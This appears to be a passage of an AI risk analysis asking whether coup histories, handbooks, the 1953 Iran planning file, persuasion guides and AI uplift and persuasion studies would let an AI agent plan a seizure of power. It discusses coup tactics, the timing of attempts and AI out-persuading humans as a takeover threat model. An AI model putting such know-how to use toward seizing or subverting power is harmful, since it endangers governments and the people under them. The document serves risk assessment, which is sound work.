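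Some events in the record may never have happened. For *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists and got 2,141 candidates. They checked 1,259 of these individually and rejected about 810. For 171 they found no evidence of any action against the government, and in another 167 nobody had openly tried to take power. Many of those 167 were plots or rumours. Powell and Thyne exclude plots from their data, partly because governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them as an excuse for repression. The news reports used to train language models presumably describe many of these invented plots without marking them as invented.

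After this cleaning, Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. In the Cline Center's data, 472 of 880 attempts succeeded, or 54%, if we leave out conspiracies.

### Why about half of coups succeed

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), an economics working paper, argues that the success rate of past coups, about one half, measures how much risk plotters will accept for the reward. Plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the paper concludes that the rate contains no information about the strength of the governments they attack. On this argument, the rate does not show that a plan copied from a real coup has an even chance of working.

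A short calculation shows how this works. Let $b$ be what a plotter gains if the coup succeeds, $k$ what he loses if it fails, and $P$ the chance of success. On average he gets

$$Pb - (1-P)k$$

which is positive only when $P$ is greater than $k/(b+k)$. If success would be as good as failure would be bad, he should move once his chance passes one half. If failure would be three times as bad as success would be good, he should wait for three quarters. Now suppose that plotters' chances rise slowly, that they judge them correctly, and that they act as soon as they reach the threshold. Every coup then starts at the threshold, so the share that succeeds equals the threshold. A government that strengthens its defences will face fewer coups, but those it does face will succeed as often as before.

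*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) reports that coup attempts have become rarer over time while their success rate has stayed comparatively stable. Capozza adds that the rate is highest for the plotters with the least firepower. Both findings fit quite well with the idea that the success rate reflects the odds plotters require before they act. Capozza's finding would be odd if the rate measured strength, but it makes sense if poorly armed plotters demand better odds.

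Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colonel's coup plan has a 2% chance of success in 99 months out of 100 and a 50% chance in the remaining month. He considers his chances every month and acts only in the good one. If there are many colonels like him, historians will record that half of their coups succeed. Somebody who carried out the same plan in a month chosen at random would succeed only about 2.5% of the time, because the colonel's success depended mostly on when he acted.

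The assumptions are strong, though. Plotters may be overconfident and succeed less often than they expect. Their chances may also jump suddenly, for example when a president falls ill, and then many coups would start well above the threshold. The success rate isn't perfectly constant either. In Powell and Thyne's data, 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded, though that is a small sample.

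Baker and colleagues instead assume that a coup attempt takes place whenever the participants would gain from overthrowing the government, and that the government's strength affects only what happens next. On that view, the success rate does contain information about governments, and a plan copied into a similar country would keep more of that success rate. They don't regard the fall in the number of coups as settled evidence for any one cause, since stronger governments, weaker motives and changes in what plotters know could each produce it.

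The conspiracies recorded by the Cline Center give some support to Capozza's main point, that plotters are choosy. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. That figure still leaves out plotters who weighed their chances and gave up without being discovered, and nobody knows how many there were.

Capozza's argument doesn't rule out that an agent able to watch a country and wait might choose its moment as well as the colonel does. But the agent would need to judge the state of a particular army and government at a particular time, and no list of past coups contains that information.

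### Narrative histories

Histories include much that the lists omit, such as the plotters' names, their grievances and the order of events. They are selective about which coups they cover and which parts of them. According to a review in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Naunihal Singh complains in his book *Seizing Power* that scholars mostly write about why coups happen and what follows, pay little attention to how they unfold, and seldom study failed coups.

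It is hard to learn what works from histories that cover only successful coups. Suppose nine out of ten successful coups began with a certain move. If nine out of ten failed coups began with it too, the move made no difference, but a reader of these histories can't discover this. A model trained on them couldn't either, and it would confidently propose the move.

Singh also has a theory of why coups succeed that bears on how much a written account could teach. He rejects the view that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and also the view that it resembles a violent election. Instead, he thinks that soldiers and officials try to guess which side everyone else will support, and join that side. Baker and colleagues formalise a similar idea. In their model a coup succeeds if the share of people who join it, $A$, is at least as large as the government's strength,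 $\theta$:

$$A \ge \theta$$

If $\theta$ is zero or less, the government falls whatever anyone does. If it is above one, the government survives even if everyone joins. In between, the result depends on how many people join, and each person decides with only a private, imperfect impression of $\theta$.

If Singh is right, the moves recorded in a history worked partly because of what several hundred people happened to believe about each other that day. Historians can recover some of those beliefs from interviews and trials, usually years later. They can seldom establish what the people who stayed at home would have done if the radio had announced something different. Powell and Thyne mention Senegal in 1962, where the prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led a coup attempt that failed because he couldn't win enough support in the military. That explains the result, but it wouldn't help someone find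 out in advance whether he had enough support.

Some histories have titles that sound like instructions. Rory Cormac's *How to Stage a Coup* is a popular account of covert action, mostly of what states have secretly done to other states. A review published by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, praises it as a readable history full of remarkable anecdotes. One describes an American proposal to get rid of Fidel Castro by faking the second coming of Christ, with submarines firing star shells into the night sky to start an uprising. The book ends with advice on how democracies can protect themselves.

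The proposal was a real plan from a government with enormous resources, and it appears in a work of non-fiction, but it was still ridiculous. An agent that judged plans by their origin, trusting non-fiction and distrusting novels, would wrongly trust it.

### Handbooks

Edward Luttwak, a military strategist who has worked as a US government contractor and consultant, published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968. It is the strongest of the handbooks and has stayed in print for decades. The revised edition (Luttwak, 2016) has chapters on what a coup is, when one is possible, and its strategy, planning and execution. The appendices cover the economics of repression, tactics and statistics.

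Luttwak's advice is general because his book is for readers in any country. It describes the types of people a plotter would need and the stages he would go through. Nearly forty pages on when a coup is possible come first, so Luttwak doesn't promise that his method works everywhere. He compares the book to a cookery book that should let "any layman equipped with enthusiasm—and the right ingredients" carry out a coup, as quoted in The Nation's *The Coup Next Time*.

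The condition about ingredients matters more than the rest of the sentence. Luttwak locates a coup outside the government but inside the state, among the permanent civil service, the armed forces and the police. The ingredients are therefore people with posts in those bodies who will take the plotter's side. Capozza's model is consistent with this. In it, plotters get their weight from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and adding people who have none of these contributes nothing. An enthusiastic layman has none of them, and a handbook does not supply them.

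One reader who did have a command was General Mohammad Oufkir of Morocco. Luttwak likes to say that Oufkir died during a failed coup in 1972 with a copy of the handbook in his possession. As the book's author, Luttwak has an obvious interest in the story, and The Nation remarks that it would be more impressive if the coup had succeeded. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence for or against the handbook. Oufkir may have owned the book without following it. And since about half of coups fail, he could have followed excellent advice and still failed. If the handbook raised his chances from 50% to 70%, he would fail three times in ten.

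*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing coups from 1950 to 2017 in which plotters achieved one objective that handbooks commonly recommend with coups in which they didn't. Plotters who achieved it were significantly more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and plotters whose coups are going well for other reasons probably find the objective easier to achieve. Matthews also found evidence that governments can make plotters less likely to achieve the objective by taking a particular precaution beforehand.

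This second finding points to a weakness of any published method of seizing power, which is that the target can read it too. Luttwak's publisher says that the 1968 edition inspired precautions against coups around the world. In a review the publisher quotes, Charles Glass found as much wisdom in the revised edition about stopping a coup as about carrying one out. Advice that worked well in 1968 may therefore work less well now, partly because so many people read it. But governments forget and grow careless, so the book isn't worthless to a plotter.

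Singh objects more fundamentally that Luttwak treats a coup too much as a contest of secrecy, speed and tactical skill, in which the more competent side wins. If success depends instead on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do, a perfectly executed plan can fail because of a rumour that the other side is winning. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since speed and secrecy also affect what people believe, but it matters for an AI system choosing among written plans. A judge that had learned from Luttwak would score a plan on its tactics and could not account for the effect of rumours.

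Handbooks and the historical record aren't independent sources either. Two of the 14 lists that Powell and Thyne merged came from handbooks, Luttwak's and Gregor Ferguson's *Coup d'État: A Practical Manual* (1987). The Cline Center also used the 1979 edition of Luttwak's book as a source for the first version of its dataset. Powell and Thyne rejected 20 of the 84 events they took from Luttwak. They could find no evidence for about a quarter of those 20, though they think he may have known about them from his own work in foreign policy. A claim that a model finds in both a handbook and a dataset may therefore come from a single source.

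### The planning file for Iran, 1953

In August 1953 the CIA, with British help, overthrew Mohammad Mossadeq, the prime minister of Iran. The operation is unusually well documented because the CIA wrote three secret histories of it for its own use. Donald Wilber, one of the chief planners, finished the earliest in March 1954. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, reports that the CIA has released heavily redacted parts of the other two, but has officially released only one sentence of Wilber's.

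Wilber's history became public anyway when a former official gave it to *The New York Times*, which put virtually all of it on the web in 2000. The National Security Archive (2000) then republished it. The main text runs to about 200 pages, with chapters on drafting the plan, on putting pressure on the shah and on what the agency learned. The appendices contain an initial plan cabled to headquarters on 1 June 1953, a fuller draft written in London, and two papers on the military side, one of them a later critique. Few texts about a power grab seem to come closer to an executable plan, because the coup succeeded and the documents specify who would act, against whom and with what resources.

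But the coup didn't go according to plan. Three successive chapters are titled "The First Try", "Apparent Failure" and "The Shah Is Victorious". The first attempt to remove Mossadeq failed, and the one sentence that the CIA has officially released, "Headquarters spent a day featured by depression and despair", fits the mood of the days that followed. Crowds and soldiers in Tehran then brought the government down within the same week.

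Whether the plan worked depends on whether "the plan" means the ordered list of steps or everything the CIA had prepared. The list of steps failed, but much of the preparation was still in place after that first failure, including the agents, the money and General Fazlollah Zahedi, the man the CIA had chosen as the next prime minister.

Most of what historians dispute happened between the first attempt and the last. In April 2000, after reading the summary and the plans but before the main text appeared, Mark Gasiorowski, whom the Archive describes as the most prominent scholar of the coup, listed two open questions about the stage at which it succeeded. They were whether Ayatollah Kashani, a leading cleric, had helped to organise the crowds, and whether the CIA's team had organised fake crowds of supporters of the communist Tudeh party.

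Gasiorowski had no doubt that the CIA had prepared the ground for Mossadeq's overthrow and managed the whole affair. He thought the plans thoroughly refuted the account, common among Iranian monarchists in exile, of a popular uprising on behalf of the shah. MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) reached the same conclusion when the full history came out. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup* (2013), the agency has since acknowledged its part. Powell and Thyne think the coup probably would not have happened without the CIA, but they count it as a coup because Iranians carried out the overthrow.

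The British role is a smaller point of disagreement. A press account reproduced on the Iranian history website Iran Chamber Society describes it as pivotal in starting and planning the operation. Gasiorowski thought it was larger than historians had known but still subordinate to the American role.

The file may also be unreliable as a record of what happened. Wilber wasn't in Iran during the coup, so he relied on cables and on interviews with people who were. Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, warned that the documents might reflect their authors' biases as much as the facts. Gasiorowski accepted that Wilber must have lost or misunderstood some details of such a fast-moving week, but he expected no major errors. The plans also contain at least one suggestion, to use counterfeit Iranian money, that Gasiorowski wasn't sure anyone acted on. A model that learned from the file could easily treat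 such a suggestion as something that was done and that helped the coup.

The planners also had a low opinion of the people they were dealing with. The London draft refers to the "recognized incapacity of Iranians to plan or act in a thoroughly logical manner". This prejudice is a reason to be cautious about planning files in general, because planners write down their mistaken beliefs as confidently as their correct ones.

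A reader of the file mostly lacks what the CIA and the British already had before they started writing it. The British had a network of agents who could influence members of parliament, and the CIA had its own propaganda network. The planners could pay Zahedi and his military colleagues large sums, at least $50,000, before the coup. They also expected clerical leaders and organisations to play a major part. Above all, they could put pressure on a shah who had the legal power to dismiss his prime minister, which is why the CIA described the plan as "quasi-legal". They were prepared to go ahead even if he refused, but the dismissal let the soldiers and officials who sided with them claim they were acting lawfully.

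A reader can now learn all of this from the file. But learning that the CIA had a network in Tehran doesn't give the reader one, and some of what its agents knew about whom to trust was probably never written down. The CIA was an outsider in Iran, as an AI system would be almost anywhere, and it succeeded only because it had spent years acquiring insiders. A planning file written by outsiders is useful mainly to other outsiders who have also acquired insiders.

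When the *Times* published the main text, it tried to black out the names of nearly all the Iranians in it, fearing that the government in Tehran would punish them. Some readers soon found a way to see the hidden words, so the paper replaced the pages with more secure ones. The Archive used the more secure version, although it noted that most of the people known to be in the document had died or left Iran long before. Even a complete copy would be a plan that relied on people most of whom can no longer carry it out, in support of a monarchy that the 1979 revolution abolished.

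## What a written plan leaves out

The planning file for Iran is out of date, and most written plans have other gaps. Writers skip the steps they take for granted, and some skills come only with practice. The facts that decide the outcome are often local and soon change. Opponents can read the same books, and a coup also depends on what other people believe on the day. A capable reader can make up for some of these gaps with general knowledge, but not all.

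### Steps that go without saying

How often people write about things differs greatly from how often those things happen. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this mismatch reporting bias. It reports that in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

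Their figures on crashes show how large the distortion can be. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Dividing mentions by crashes gives each plane crash about 2,700 times as many mentions as each motorcycle crash. (This is crude, because the text isn't limited to one year or one country.)

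Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons. Writers try to be informative, so they leave out what readers already know, such as that someone who paid for a book then owned it. Writers also choose what interests people, so "won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

The two reasons produce different kinds of gap. A historian of a coup doesn't mention that the lorries had fuel, because readers assume it, or which corporal had the key to the vehicle yard, because readers don't care. Somebody trying to repeat the coup would need both the fuel and the key. He could work out the need for fuel from common sense, but not who had the key.

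Writers do mention ordinary steps when something goes wrong. Gordon and Van Durme point out that readers can infer from "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, readers can learn to check the fuel from a story about a column of soldiers that ran out of it. Accounts of failed coups should therefore be a good source of ordinary steps, but Singh complains that scholars seldom study failed coups.

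Reporting bias also makes it harder for models that learn from text to tell likely events from unlikely ones, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues. People who learn from words alone have a similar problem. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the inadequate information about colour in what sighted people say. Likewise, an agent's judge that has only read about coups may greatly overestimate how often officers accept bribes, because a refused bribe seldom makes a good story.

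### Skill that comes with practice

People who can do something well often can't write down everything they know about doing it. Sociologists and philosophers call this tacit knowledge. In the classic study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist of science Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. Collins reported that no laboratory had built one from written sources alone, and that the scientists who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already done it.

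These readers were professional physicists with equipment, money and a strong motive, so a lack of background knowledge doesn't explain the result. Secrecy may explain some of it, since the laboratories were rivals and didn't always tell each other everything. But even a scientist who wants to help can leave out something important if he doesn't know it matters.

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, made a similar argument about militants in *Beyond the Internet* (2010). He argued that online manuals can teach abstract technical knowledge but not practical skill, which comes from experience, and that militants who rely on manuals tend to make mistakes that hands-on training would have corrected. Cases like these probably overstate the point somewhat, because police are more likely to catch incompetent plotters than competent ones.

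The tacit skill needed to seize power is mostly skill with people. A handbook can advise a plotter to sound out a colonel carefully, but it can't teach him to tell from the colonel's tone when to change the subject. Tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle when the learner can practise safely and see the results, as the physicists could, but a plotter can't safely practise recruiting officers.

### Facts that belong to one place and time

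Suppose a plan depends on ten people who hold particular posts, and each has a one-in-three chance of leaving within a year. These numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme for army officers. The chance that all ten are still in place is about 13% after six months and $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%, after a year. Historians usually publish decades after the events, and even the newest text a model learned from is some months old.

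An agent that can search the news could update the names in a written plan, since governments announce senior appointments. It would have more trouble learning facts such as whether the new commander owes his career to the president or has quarrelled with his deputy, because the people who know have good reasons not to write them down.

Sometimes a coup's outcome depends on a fact about the whole country. The military historian Danny Orbach gives an example in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), his review of Singh's book. In February 1936 a group of junior Japanese officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several leaders and occupied large parts of the area. The army's senior officers seemed divided, and some of the undecided had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and said he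 would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals didn't act. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, so their support collapsed.

In Germany in July 1944, both the plotters and their enemies took it for granted that the army wouldn't follow a coup while Hitler was alive. When he survived the bomb, the plotters' assurances that the whole army was with them were no longer credible. A general method for seizing power would have needed a different exception for each country, and a reader without local knowledge might not have known that one was needed.

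General theories can have the same weakness, because they come from particular cases. Orbach objects that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and that Singh's statistics start in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. A model that learned Singh's conclusions might apply lessons from Ghana to a country where they don't hold.

### Opponents with the same books

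Governments can change their defences after a plan for seizing power is published, as they did after Luttwak's handbook came out, whereas a gas laser works the same way after somebody publishes a paper about it.

Suppose a plotter can choose between two methods, and the government can guard against only one. He succeeds 80% of the time with the unguarded method and 20% of the time with the guarded one. If a famous book recommends one method and the government has read it, the government will guard against that method, and a plotter who follows the book will succeed 20% of the time. He would do better to use the other method, but only until the government expects that. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random, which gives him a 50% chance. He has learned from the book that the two methods exist, but its recommendation doesn't improve his chances.

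A government can also query the same language model as the plotter and see which plans it proposes most often. An agent that samples widely therefore has a slight advantage, because a plan the model rarely proposes is harder to anticipate, though it may still be unworkable.

The attempted coup in Turkey in 2016 is often cited as a case of published advice failing. A reviewer for Good Authority, a political science website, had written that after every failed coup she would wonder why the plotters hadn't read Singh's book. According to Orbach, the Turkish plotters did exactly what Singh would have recommended: they took over a major television station and tried to make it look as if the coup had already succeeded. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that soldiers took over a second broadcaster and a newspaper. President Erdoğan then addressed the country through an aide's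 iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

Nothing in these reviews suggests that Erdoğan's side had read Singh. The case is better evidence that advice goes out of date. Controlling a television station mattered more in Ghana in the 1960s and 1970s, when people had few other sources of news. Good evidence that opponents adapted to a particular text is hard to find, partly because the main effect of adapting would be coups that never took place.

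### What the other officers believe

Singh argues that soldiers in a coup join the side they expect others to join, a situation game theorists call a coordination game. Even a plan with accurate local facts might therefore fail. He supported the theory with a list of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana, and a study of the failed Soviet coup of 1991.

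Consider an officer who has to choose a side. Let $r$ be the chance, in his estimation, that the rebels will win. Let $L$ be what he loses if he ends up on the losing side, and let $d$ be the value he puts on backing the government for its own sake, which is negative if he prefers the rebels. If he joins the rebels, he expects $-(1-r)L$. If he stays loyal, he expects $d - rL$. Joining is better when

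$$r > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d}{2L}$$

If ending up on the losing side is 10 points worse for an officer than ending up on the winning side, and his loyalty to the government is worth 2 points, he joins the rebels once he thinks they have more than a 60% chance of winning. An officer who prefers the rebels by 2 points joins at 40%. As the punishment for losing gets worse, both thresholds move closer to 50% and the officers' politics matter less.

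This fits Singh's interviews in Ghana, in which most people said that their political beliefs had little effect on their choice, and that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers made them back the likely winner. The formula also allows for Orbach's objection that ideology sometimes matters a great deal. If $d$ is as large as $L$, the threshold is 100%, and the officer won't join, whatever outcome he expects. Many German officers in 1944 and Japanese officers in 1936 may have been in roughly that position once they knew what Hitler or the emperor wanted.

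Each officer's estimate of $r$ depends on what he thinks the others will do, and their estimates depend partly on him. If everyone expects the rebels to win, most officers join and the rebels win, but they lose if everyone expects them to. The same army with the same weapons and plan can therefore produce either result.

The Soviet coup is Singh's most striking example. The plotters were at the top of the state and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their own troops wouldn't obey them and called off the attack on the parliament.

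Rank matters in this theory because people find it easier to believe that a general has the army behind him. Singh compared coups led by generals, by the majors and colonels who command fighting units, and by captains and lower ranks, and found that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) uses a separate list of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and divides officers slightly differently, into "elite officers", who already belonged to the political leadership, and "combat officers", who didn't. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%.

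Rank and political position usually go together, but not always. Albrecht and colleagues count Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as a combat officer coup even though a general took part. They count his 1954 coup as an elite one because he belonged to the ruling junta by then, although he was still a colonel.

These figures suggest that the same written plan would be much more useful to a minister of defence than to a captain. They don't measure how much more, because the two groups probably used different plans in different circumstances. They also don't prove that beliefs are the cause. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, objects that higher rank may just bring more force. The objection is reasonable, but the colonels who directly command the fighting units do worse than the generals above them, and the Soviet plotters had plenty of force.

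Other critics doubt that persuasion is as powerful as Singh thinks. The Strategy Bridge discusses an attempt in Ghana in 1967 that Singh regards as a near success because the plotters controlled the information reaching senior officers. The attempt collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters. The review also suggests that plotters may be able to send a convincing message only if the government is already unpopular, in which case the message isn't the real cause.

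Capozza starts from a similar coordination problem but gives more weight to fear. In his model, the winners purge the losers, so undecided officers hurry to pick a side. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a coup, up to the point where the junta seems too dangerous to join.

On any of these accounts, somebody planning a coup needs to know what particular officers expect each other to do that week. No earlier text could have contained this information, and an officer who is asked directly has good reason to lie.

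### Tests with household chores and towers of blocks

Researchers have measured the gap between describing a task and doing it mostly in harmless settings. In an early test, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, 2022) asked language models to write plans for chores such as making breakfast, then ran the plans in a simulated home. Ten people judged whether the steps would accomplish the task, and the simulator checked whether it could carry them out.

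People judged 77.9% of GPT-3's plans correct, compared with 70.1% of plans written by humans, but the simulator could run only 7.8% of GPT-3's. Some failures were omissions of the kind that Gordon and Van Durme describe, such as not opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Others were only a matter of wording. The simulator couldn't process "open TV" as an instruction to switch the TV on, though any person would have understood it. The 7.8% therefore overstates how much knowledge was missing.

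Huang and colleagues then matched each step to the closest action the simulator allowed, and had the model write its next step based on that action. The share of plans that ran rose to 73.1%, while the share that people judged correct fell to 66.1%, partly because the simulator didn't support every action the chores required.

A smaller model answered the task "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed", and human judges sometimes accepted plans like that. Huang and colleagues think the judges took the missing steps for granted too. A judge who shares the writer's assumptions won't notice what the writer left out, which is one reason reading is a poor way to choose between plans.

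Newer models can handle much longer plans. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles in which it had to rearrange towers of blocks one block at a time. The model found the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with more than 100 target blocks. Two conventional planning programs struggled at about 25, though at least one of them had only 60 seconds per puzzle. When the researchers disguised the puzzles as abstract graphs, Gemini began to fail at around 90 targets and failed consistently after 150. When they put two targets in each tower, so that the model could no longer deal with each tower separately, it solved about as many puzzles but found the shortest plan only half as often.

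Like Corrêa and colleagues, Bohnet and colleagues gave the model complete rules and a complete starting position, so we can learn little from the result about missing knowledge. The puzzles also have no opponent and no one whose beliefs matter.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best test of whether instructions produce physical results comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a stated goal for each task, but no protocols. They had to find out what to do and choose the right materials from a list that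 included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

Everyone could use the web. A random half (77 people) could also use the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

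The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A chatbot could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

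The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it was so small that this is weak evidence that the chatbots made no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the web-only group and 40% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. Fewer people succeeded than expected, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits Collins's view if watching somebody work teaches what instructions can't. In the molecular cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, chatbot users asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones no more often than the web-only group, because the chatbots often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor,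 yet more than half of the web-only group succeeded. Practice, videos and clear results seem to have replaced the mentor for many of them.

The trial did not test the models of 2026. Its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were added only in about the last two weeks. Better models could stop giving wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer of these mistakes. A lack of manual skill might be harder to fix by chat. The participants were also beginners with four hours of training in using chatbots, and some hardly used them. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could enable, and the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models and users in the trial.

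Neither the trial nor the planning tests cover everything that a power grab requires:

| Setting | Ordinary steps | Practised skill | Local facts | Opponent | Other people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chores | Planner must supply them | Not needed | Planner can't see the home | None | Irrelevant |
| Block puzzles | Stated in the rules | Not needed | Stated in full | None | Irrelevant |
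| Biology trial | Novice must find them | Needed | Mostly visible in the laboratory | None | Irrelevant |
| Coup | Plotter must supply them | Needed | Mostly hidden | Yes | Often decisive |

### What a capable reader can fill in

The best objection is that readers constantly fill in what writers leave out. Recipe writers don't tell cooks to take eggs out of their shells. If writers omit what they expect readers to know, a reader who knows enough can supply it, and large language models have a great deal of general knowledge.

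Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found evidence of this in models that are now old. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention the colour of an ordinary banana. RoBERTa, a small language model, also answered that most bananas are green. The researchers then tested larger models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. Choosing the colour that books mention most often with each object gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. With five examples to guide it, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored 19.7% and the largest 82.3%, so the largest had learned some colours that simple word counts get wrong. Liu and colleagues allow that the large models may have remembered longer passages that state the colour, and they think it is too early to generalise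 from colours to other kinds of common sense.

A current model can probably use general knowledge to fill in most of the ordinary steps that a written plan omits. For example, it is unlikely to leave out fuel for the lorries. It can't recover details that historians left out because they were dull, such as which corporal had the key, but those are local facts that would have changed since then anyway.

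Good advice does much less to solve the problem of tacit skill. The novices in the laboratory learned by trial and error with harmless materials. Advice may shorten that process, and the chatbot group's extra progress suggests that it does. A plotter can't learn by trial and error, so he has to start with most of the skill he needs.

General knowledge supplies no local facts, although it can tell a reader which ones to look for. A plotter who knows he must find out whom the palace guard obeys is better off than one who hasn't thought of it, but he still has to find out. An AI agent would have to as well, whatever means it used.

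General knowledge gives a plotter little advantage over the government, because the government's advisers can consult the same books and models. The plotter gains only if the government is careless.

Written plans barely address the problem of other people's beliefs, since a reader can't learn from a book which side the soldiers in front of him expect to win. People who work with those soldiers every day may know without having read anything, which may be part of why elite officers succeed at seizing power so much more often than combat officers.

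## Manipulation guides, code and rules that work as written

Someone usually has to carry out a written plan, and most of what the plan leaves out concerns how to do that. Some actions need almost no such work. A letter of resignation, for example, removes a minister from office once the minister signs it. When the action is itself a piece of text, a written plan for it is almost ready to use, and the reply to the concern about rare text is weakest here.

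A persuasive message still has no effect until a reader acts on it, a program until a computer runs it, and a proposal in an organisation governed by software until that software accepts it. Readers are much less predictable than computers or software.

### Persuasion

Sales manuals, books on influence and guides to manipulation mostly contain general principles (people like to return favours), scripts, and stories in which the method worked. Psychologists have tested some of the principles, such as getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one. The stories are much weaker evidence because they leave out people who used the same lines and failed, just as some histories cover only successful coups.

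There is better evidence on how well AI systems persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The preprint came out in June, and the researchers have since added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Persuasion was measured as the shift in ratings compared with the shift after a chat about a neutral topic.

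Most of the human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
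| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Some of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinions by about 13 points. (The last row uses only AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.)

The coaching is the part most relevant to guides. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Few manuals offer that much help. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

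The AI's instructions simply told it to provide information, a strategy that had done best in earlier research. The AI could follow them better than a person because it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the shift in opinion correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

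So the same short piece of advice was a workable plan for the AI but much less workable for a champion debater, because an AI system has some resources that the guide's author never had in mind.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on techniques typical of manipulation guides (stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening) than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a clean test of the techniques.

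In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

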